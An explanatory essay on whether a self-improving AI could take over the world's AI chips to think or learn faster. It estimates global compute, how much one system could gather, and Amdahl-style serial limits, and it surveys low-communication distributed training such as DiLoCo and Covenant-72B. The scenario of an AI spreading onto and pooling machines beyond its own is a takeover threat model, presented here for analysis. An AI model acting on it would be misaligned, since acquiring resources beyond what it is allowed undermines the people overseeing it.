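# Could a self-improving AI use the world's computing power to think far faster? Pooled computing and the limits on learning speed

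## What it means for an AI to think faster or learn faster

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Writers have discussed it since the early 1960s. In one version, a capable system also spreads from the machines it started on to many others and runs on all of them together, which lets it think and learn far faster. Even if one AI controlled every computer on Earth, would any practical limit on its speed remain?

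More computers nearly always let a system do more work in total. They shorten a given piece of work only to the extent that its parts can run at the same time, and only if data, experiments and the links between machines keep up. How much these limits matter depends on which of several things "faster" means.

### From Good's machines to self-improving AI

The British statistician I. J. Good described the pooling of machines before he wrote his better-known passage on self-improvement. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely that they could act as one, an advantage over human committees, which have to rely on speech. If the communication were close enough, whether there was one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". He added that a machine could improve itself by becoming larger, but noted in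 a footnote that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might face "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can. Good did not put much weight on this doubt, and he guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978.

I. J. Good made the famous argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument concerns ability and leaves open how long each round of design would take. Good expected electronic pulses to be perhaps a million times as fast as the brain's, but he still thought the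 machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so many things at once. He was unsure, because some of the brain's parallel working might only compensate for unreliable neurons, and a machine with reliable parts could manage with less.

Later writers returned to both ideas. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists large computer networks that might "wake up" among the routes to superhuman intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. His definition applies whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, whether humans still do most of the research or AI does it alone, and whether the gains soon fizzle out or explode. "Self-improvement" has the same broad sense here.

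In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 (cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They say it could produce faster-than-exponential growth, but note that in finite natural systems, frictions typically slow such growth into an S-shaped curve long before anything becomes infinite. They add that nobody knows at what point those frictions would begin for AI research.

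### How a language model learns and runs

Most leading AI systems are built around a language model, a neural network that predicts text. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a parameter or weight. Training uses data to adjust these weights.

The first stage is pre-training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts each next token, a piece of text roughly the size of a short word. An algorithm compares the predictions with the real text and changes every parameter slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error. The computers process a batch of examples in parallel, combine the resulting corrections, and update the parameters once before starting the next batch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months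 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Sometimes the score comes from human judgements, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer without human involvement. However, the steps of RL must happen in order, because the model has to finish an attempt before a person or computer can score it.

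A language model "thinks" during inference, which means running the trained model with its parameters fixed. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought this way before they answer. A model can learn new facts from the text it is given, but in current systems this doesn't change its parameters, so lasting learning requires more training.

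*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter in the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), explains that chips can process all the tokens of a user's prompt together because they exist from the start. But each token of the reply depends on the tokens before it, so generating it is a serial step, meaning one that cannot begin until the previous step has finished.

### Measuring speed

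Computing power, or compute, is measured in arithmetic operations. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a compact number format common in AI work.

Arithmetic needs data, so a chip's speed also depends on bandwidth, the amount of data that a memory or a link can move per second. The same textbook's chapter *All About Rooflines* puts the bandwidth of the H100's main memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing the chip's FLOP/s by that bandwidth shows that it can do about 300 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. A task that does far fewer operations per byte leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so a count of FLOP/s can badly overstate how fast the task will run.

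Two further measures of the whole system are throughput, the total work it finishes per second, and latency, the time one step or one message takes from start to end. Improving one can worsen the other. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates the best possible figures for LLaMA 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on eight of Google's chips. When the chips generate a single text, each token takes about 5 milliseconds, which gives 200 tokens per second. When they generate eight texts at once, total throughput more than triples to 659 tokens per second, but each token takes 12 milliseconds, so each text advances at only 82 tokens per second and takes more than twice as long to finish.

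Latency matters most when a task has many serial steps, because their delays add up. If a model running on eight chips takes 5 milliseconds per token, a 6,000-token chain of thought takes 30 seconds. Adding a million more sets of eight chips, each working on its own text, would not shorten that time.

### Four meanings of "faster"

In the first sense, an AI thinks faster if it has lower latency, meaning it finishes a single line of thought sooner. It can do this by taking each step more quickly or by taking fewer steps.

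Thinking faster can also mean following more lines of thought at once. This is throughput, and additional computers increase it directly, since each can run another copy of the model. The two senses are easy to confuse because both produce more thought per day. A thousand copies can do a thousand days' worth of separate tasks in one day, but they can't finish a thousand-day project that quickly if each day's work depends on the result of the day before. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a similar distinction, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, while a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that split into parts.

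The other two senses concern learning. In one, a developer, or an AI in the developer's place, can complete the same amount of training in fewer days. Many chips can process the examples within a batch at once, but the model's updates happen one after another.

Finally, a system may learn more per example or per day. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example or trial, and it depends on the learner and its training method. Extra chips do not raise it by themselves, although they may make it possible to use a larger model or a more compute-intensive method that does. Learning per day also depends on how quickly new examples arrive. More computers can produce more examples from a simulated game, but the number of examples from a clinic depends on how many patients it sees.

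### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

How far can extra processors shorten a job that is partly serial? The standard answer goes back to Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, who was arguing against the view that the future lay in joining many computers together. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) he estimated that "housekeeping", the management of data, made up 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and that it appeared to be sequential. Special-purpose design might halve that share. Even so, he reckoned, the overhead alone would cap throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate. His paper contains no equation. The formula that now bears his name came later:

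speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the fraction of a single processor's time on the job that is spent on serial work, and N is the number of processors. Adding processors doesn't shorten the serial part, but it divides the time for the remaining share, 1 − s, by N.

Suppose a job would take one processor 100 days. If 1% of it is serial, one day of the work must be done in order, and the other 99 days' worth can run in parallel.

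| Processors (N) | Serial part | Parallel part | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 99 days | 1 |
| 100 | 1 day | 0.99 days | about 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | about 9 seconds | 99.99 |
| without limit | 1 day | approaches zero | 100 |

The first hundred processors cut the job from 100 days to two, and the next 999,900 save less than one more day. Adding processors can't shorten the one day of serial work, so the speedup can't exceed 1/s, or 100. The formula also overstates the speedup because it ignores the time processors spend communicating. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance of one, since they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at once.

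Still, s depends on the job and how it is done, so a better algorithm can reduce it. Faster sequential hardware raises the ceiling on speed without changing s. If the serial part takes half a day instead of a day, the job can finish in half a day. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories objected to a different assumption. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) he reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for simulations of stress in a beam, of waves and of fluid flow. The serial share of these programs was 0.4 to 0.8%. With that share of a fixed job, Amdahl's formula would allow a speed-up of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson's explanation was that people rarely run a fixed job on a larger machine. They give it a larger problem, with a finer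 grid for example, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel part grows with the machine and the serial part hardly grows. If s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then

scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1)s′

For a million processors and s′ = 1%, this comes to about 990,000.

Both formulas are correct, and they agree when applied to the same job. In the enlarged job, the serial work is only about one part in a hundred million of the work a single processor would have to do, and Amdahl's formula with that value of s also gives 990,000. But the enlarged job takes just as long on the large machine as the small job took on one processor. Gustafson's reply is therefore a good reason to expect enormous throughput from pooled computers, but not to expect a fixed job to finish sooner.

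Much therefore depends on where serial work comes from, and some of it comes from people. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people who direct AI agents. The agents are the processors, and the decisions that only a person can make are the serial share. The model does not cover an AI that sets its own goals, which would not need a person to make those decisions.

Other serial work comes from the problem itself. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver must work through a long chain of steps. Many easy puzzles may need as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning, planning and physical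 simulation are serial in this way. Their argument rests on a widely held assumption in complexity theory, and they limit it to the hardest instances of a problem. Many practical instances may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A self-improving AI could therefore avoid some serial work by finding a parallel or approximate method, and it would have a strong reason to look for one.

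Particular cases help separate the limits. An inventory of the world's AI chips helps show the limit on access, or how much of the total one system could gather. Attempts to train one model on distant computers isolate the limit on communication. Serial steps, which must happen one after another, limit a planet-sized training run worked out on paper, the speed of a single chain of thought, and the work of 950 agents at once. Comparing language models with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows the role of data. A drug trial and a chip factory isolate physical delay, and Anthropic's AI research in 2026 isolates the compute needed for experiments. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of self-improving machines isolates generation time, the length of one round of improvement.

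## How much computing the world has and how much one system could gather

The world has no official register of AI chips. The most complete public count is *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI estimates how many specialised AI chips the large designers have sold, then converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). For each type of chip, it divides the peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

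An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit format, twice its 16-bit rate. Most other chips speed up by a similar factor, so the choice of format rarely changes the count. The unit is based on chips' rated speed and doesn't account for differences in memory or in the links between chips.

### From sales figures to a count of chips

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the total but doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells. Epoch AI therefore splits the company's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each share by an estimated average price. The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China.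 Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

The evidence for other makers is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI infers Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and the price per chip from production costs. For Huawei it relies on outside analysts, and it is least confident in its figures for Amazon. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times that estimate. The count does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because the stock has grown so fast that most of it was sold in the last two years.

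### Fixing the world stock, W

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). By May, two higher estimates had been published for chips sold by the end of 2025: Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave roughly 20 million, and Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gave 21.3 million. The newest published total, from Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, is 20.2 million for 31 March 2026. This is close to the end-of-2025 figures, probably because it counts chips in operation, and a chip may take a quarter or two to go from sale to use.

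These totals are well out of date by December 2026, but growth rates allow a rough update. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimated that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 42 million H100e by September 2026.

Quarterly sales give a similar answer. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies that makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Juniewicz and You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales of computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, makers would have shipped another 22 million H100e in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to 42 or 43 million.

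If installation takes about three months, most of those chips should be running by the end of 2026. We therefore use **W = 40 million H100e** from here on. This is an extrapolation, and the true figure could easily be 30 or 50 million.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e, W is 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, assuming every chip runs at its peak. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses about 945 H100e per megawatt for a typical mix of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, so W would need about 42 gigawatts for the computing equipment. Cooling adds to this, but the newest chips need less power per operation, so 40 gigawatts is a fair round number. That is about eight times what New York City consumes, based on the comparison in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

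### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. Of the computing power added since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The chips an AI developer uses are often not the same as the chips its company owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google DeepMind gets only part of Google's, because Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for its other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates five leading developers' total chip use for research, training and inference in December 2025.

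| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. A separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were running and the developers' share was 38%. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and the share was about half. The other chips did many kinds of work, probably including running smaller developers' language models, selecting posts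 and advertisements on social media, image generation and biology.

Even the largest site holds a small part of W. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, less than 3% of W. A system that gathered the whole stock would have to work across many separate buildings.

### Phones, home computers and Bitcoin miners

W leaves out consumer devices, which in theory could add about 16 million H100e, or 40% of W. This rough estimate uses round numbers and could be wrong by a factor of two or three. It assumes that people use 5 billion smartphones, each capable of 2 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total of 5 million H100e. Another 200 million computers with gaming graphics cards, at 100 trillion operations per second each, would add 10 million, and a billion or so ordinary computers would add perhaps 1 million more.

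Very little of this could help run a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. It would fill the entire memory of 125 phones with 8 gigabytes each, and those phones would have to exchange intermediate results over wireless links for every token. Sending the model once over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take more than four days. Phones also overheat and drain their batteries when they run at full speed for long.

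Gaming computers are the main exception because each can run a smaller model without communicating much with the others. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A system could therefore use these machines for many separate, easier tasks, much as Folding@home divides protein simulations among volunteers' computers. The system would need access to millions of privately owned computers, and the copies running on them would be less capable than the original.

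Bitcoin mining machines add nothing to W, because their chips have a single function, called a hash, built into their circuits and can't multiply the matrices of a neural network. Together they compute something like 10^21 hashes per second. Each hash takes a few thousand simple operations, so their raw operation count is nearly a hundred times that of W. Only the miners' buildings and power connections would be useful, once someone had installed AI chips there.

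### The first multiplier

A system that already had all of a leading developer's chips would have about nine times as much computing power if it acquired the rest of the world's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e of the roughly 16 million in operation.

The gap has probably narrowed since. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. At the 2025 ratio of chips to power, that is about 5 million H100e each. Epoch AI also thought another year of fourfold growth was likely, which would take OpenAI to 7 million. If we take the midpoint of 6 million, W is about 7 times what one leading developer has.

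This multiplier depends on where the system starts. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers, so a system that had only the research half would have about 13 times as much computing power with W. A system that began on 10,000 H100e at a small company would have 4,000 times as much, but most of that gain would only bring it level with the leading developers.

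Seven is also an upper limit, because few of the chips are idle. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reported that AI operators take up new space as soon as builders finish it. The system would have to displace work that somebody is already paying for. It also could not use chips still in storage, which first need a finished building and a power supply. At the end of 2026, there will probably be 10 to 15 million H100e, on top of W, that chipmakers have sold but that are not yet running.

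Renting is the most obvious way to get chips, even from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Renting W at $2 per H100e-hour, roughly the 2024 price, would cost $700 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The actual cost of renting W would be higher, because a bid for every chip would raise the price. Rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thought expansion by OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

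Buying the machines would cost more upfront. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100e. At the same cost per unit, W would cost $2 trillion, if the owners were willing to sell.

The owners or a government could also hand the chips over. For instance, a government might merge the leading developers into one project, or the five largest owners might cancel their other customers' contracts. The table applies the shares from the end of 2025 to W and compares each total with the stock's ordinary growth of 2.6 times a year.

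| Chips gathered | H100e | Multiple of one leading developer | Equivalent years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five leading developers' | 15 million | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| The five largest owners' | 28 million | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| The whole of W | 40 million | 6.7 | 2.0 |

The first row is probably a little low, because the leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's total. A multiplier of about 3 is a reasonable working estimate of what one system could gather with the cooperation of several large companies or a government. Without that cooperation, the system would have to outbid everyone else for each additional chip, and even doubling its share quickly would be hard.

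The last column is the logarithm of the multiplier divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so pooling is worth fewer years of growth when growth is faster. Epoch AI estimated that growth has averaged 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, the whole of W is worth 1.6 years of growth and a multiplier of 3 is worth 11 months.

A gain of one or two years could still matter a lot if it came within weeks, especially to a developer in a close race. But a system can make this gain only once, because after it has gathered every chip, its computing power can grow only as fast as factories and builders add to the world's stock.

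The potential gain from pooling the world's computing power also shrinks as the leading developers' share grows. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their amount each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If a single developer held that much, taking over all the remaining chips would increase its computing power by only a quarter.

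## Folding@home, INTELLECT-1 and Decoupled DiLoCo: making distant computers train one model

The chips that make up W are in many buildings on several continents. A system that controlled them all could combine them on a single job only if the parts of that job didn't have to exchange results too often. Protein simulation needs almost no exchange. Training a model normally requires a very large exchange at every update, but since 2023 researchers have found ways to make the exchanges smaller and less frequent.

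### Why protein simulation splits and training does not

Folding@home, founded in 2000, simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers, connected over the internet. When it turned to the coronavirus in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), its speed peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. The true figure is uncertain because volunteers switch their machines on and off. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021), written by the project's own scientists, gives 1.01 × 10^18, based on deliberately low assumptions about each device. About 2,400 H100s could in theory match even the higher figure,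 although protein simulation uses more exact arithmetic than AI does.

Folding@home could use so many scattered machines because its researchers cut each simulation into "work units" that run independently. A volunteer's machine contacts the project's servers when it starts a unit and again when it finishes, tens of minutes to a few days later. Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020) reproduces a post in which the project contrasts this with the Summit supercomputer, which runs short calculations on thousands of chips at once.

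Some of the work still had to happen in order. To find out how the virus's spike protein opens, Zimmerman and colleagues ran a batch of simulations, mapped the shapes the protein took, and started the next batch from the most promising ones. But within a batch, no machine needed another's results.

Training is different. It is usually spread over several nodes by data parallelism, where each node is a computer or cluster that holds a full copy of the model. Each node processes its share of the batch and computes a gradient, a list with one correction for every parameter. The nodes have to exchange and average these very large gradients before any of them can update its copy and start the next batch.

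Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Training on the 14.8 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V3 would take 235,000 updates at about 63 million tokens per batch. With 32 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 21 trillion bits, and each node has to send and receive that much at every update. One exchange takes about 8 days, so the whole run would take more than 5,000 years.

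Faster links alone would not solve the problem. At 5 gigabits per second, a plausible rate between data centres, the exchanges would still take about 64 years.

### DiLoCo: exchanging results less often

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It lets the nodes train separately for a while before they combine what they have learned. One round works as follows:

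1. All M nodes start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each node makes H ordinary updates, called inner steps, on its own share of the data. Node m ends up with its own parameters, θ_m.
3. Each node computes the difference θ_old − θ_m, which records how far its training has moved each parameter.
4. The nodes average their differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_old − θ_m).
5. They all apply the same outer update, θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ), and start the next round from θ_new.

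The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ_old, which gives the plain average of the nodes' models. Douillard and his colleagues got much better results with momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one.

Since the nodes communicate once every H updates, total traffic falls by a factor of H. The original experiments raised H to as much as 500 with only a small loss of quality. The loss occurs because DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, as each node computes most of its corrections without the updates the others have made since the last exchange.

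Nodes can also shrink their messages by rounding each number to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's prediction error by 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%.

In sparsification, a node sends only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined this with quantisation. Each node sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The node recorded what it left out and added 95% of it to the next round's changes before choosing again, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually be sent. This "error feedback" may explain why 2 bits were enough here when plain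 rounding to 2 bits had failed.

The original DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst, and the nodes sit idle until it arrives. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. Short delays hardly affect the model's quality.

These savings multiply. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, 500 inner steps would cut 5,000 years of communication to about 11 years, and 4-bit numbers would cut that to 16 months. Over a 5-gigabit link, the same traffic would take about six days. Streaming could send most of it while the computers keep training, over a run that lasts weeks or months. Nobody has yet shown that a model of that size can be trained well with all these shortcuts at once.

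### Models trained over the internet

In 2024, Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The training used up to 14 nodes with eight H100s each. The nodes took 100 inner steps between exchanges and rounded their messages to 8 bits. According to Epoch AI, they computed for about 38 minutes and then communicated for 7. Lidin and colleagues give an average communication time of 8.3 minutes for the largest configuration, which means the chips were computing 82% of the time.

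INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained conventionally with a similar amount of compute. But its training took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which W could perform in a second and a half at its rated speed.

As of March 2026, the largest model that separate participants had trained together over the internet was Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. At least 70 participants joined over the whole run, though no more than 20 contributed to any one round. In each round, the chips computed for 20 minutes to complete 30 inner steps, and communication then took 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

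The participants were strangers, and some might have submitted useless or copied work. A validator therefore tested a sample of the contributions on small batches of data and selected the ones that improved the model. A single system in full control of its machines could skip much of this checking.

Lidin and colleagues assume that each node uploads at no more than 110 megabits per second and downloads at no more than 500. But by the compression arithmetic above, one node's message is about 2 gigabytes, which would take over two minutes to upload at that rate, not 70 seconds. The 70-second figure makes more sense if the limits applied to each of a node's eight chips. In that case the nodes had connections of several gigabits per second, far faster than most homes have.

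The method would also need changes to work on a much larger network. Each node downloaded every other node's messages, about 40 gigabytes per round with 20 nodes. With 10,000 nodes, each would have to download about 20 terabytes, so intermediate servers would have to combine the messages first.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The two models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distance. But it shows that 20 nodes on the internet can produce a respectable model by the standards of 2023, when Meta released LLaMA-2.

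Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because many nodes can attempt tasks separately and send back mostly text, which is tiny compared with a gradient. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes that generated chains of thought, which it used to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the text used about four times as much compute as updating the model. The nodes that generated text could work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they did not have to stop while the latest parameters were being sent.

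Devices too small to hold a full copy of a model, such as phones and most home computers, can each hold a few layers and pass intermediate results to the next device. This is one form of model parallelism. As a model's layers get wider, the traffic between devices grows in proportion to the width, but the computation grows with the square of the width, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. The company Pluralis Research has compressed the intermediate results up to a hundredfold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

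Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth probably wouldn't limit internet training any time soon. It saw gathering enough chips as the main obstacle for independent projects. The largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models such as Grok 4. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. At those rates they would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that both trends would continue. Even a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would need 100 days to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

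A system that already had W would not face that obstacle, and most of its chips would be in large data centres with fast connections. Google's recent experiments are closer to this situation.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: training that continues when machines fail

In the methods above, the nodes still work in step, so a slow or broken node can hold up all the others. This becomes a serious problem in very large systems, where failures are frequent. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, a cluster of 1.2 million every 26 seconds, and a cluster of 40 million about every 0.8 seconds.

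Decoupled DiLoCo, announced in April 2026 (Douillard, 2026), removes the need for all the chips to work in step. It divides them into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data, without waiting for the others. After each step, it sends a central synchroniser the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since its last merge.

The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided the model into 24 fragments and merged one at every step. To merge a fragment, the synchroniser needs reports from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which was one in most of the experiments. If there is time to spare, it allows a short grace period for more learners to report. It then collects their versions of the fragment, combines the changes, makes an outer update and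 sends the result to the learners. A failed learner has no influence on that merge.

The learners do not count equally. Each one's weight is

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose a healthy learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A second learner runs at half speed and processes 12 million tokens in 12 steps, so it has half the weight. A third learner has lost half its chips and needs 24 steps to process 12 million tokens. It has a quarter of the healthy learner's weight, because it processes half as many tokens and its smaller batches give less reliable corrections.

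A test with two generations of Google's chips showed why the grace period matters. The slower learners trailed the fastest by up to 18%, and the researchers added random variation on top of that. When every merge had to include all eight learners, the system did useful work only 84% of the time. A quorum of one raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7% because most merges used just one learner's changes. Adding the grace period kept useful work at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0%. W would be a harder case because it includes chips from several makers that run different software.

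Another difficulty is that averaging shrinks the learners' changes, because the learners moved the model in almost perpendicular directions. The average of M perpendicular changes of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so with 16 learners it is only a quarter as long. Douillard, Rush and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. For a model with 2 billion parameters and 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tasks from 52.7% to 54.5%, and on image tasks from 28.2% to 33.6%.

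### What Google simulated

Google used a simulation to calculate the bandwidth needed to train a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centres. Each step was to take one second, with the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second under these conditions, while Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit messages needs 0.84 gigabits per second.

Larger models need more bandwidth. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 170 gigabits per second if its steps also took one second, and less if they took longer. That is too much for the public internet but realistic for dedicated cables between data centres. Demand for such cables is growing. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working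 on networks that span regions.

A second simulation estimated how much useful work very large clusters would do if each chip failed once a year, a deliberately harsh assumption. The table gives useful work as a share of what the cluster could do without failures. An "elastic" system can drop the failed chips and carry on with the rest after a short pause.

| Learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
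|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Douillard compares 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with 27% for conventional training that isn't elastic. The elastic version reaches 58%, which is a fairer comparison because Google already uses elastic training.

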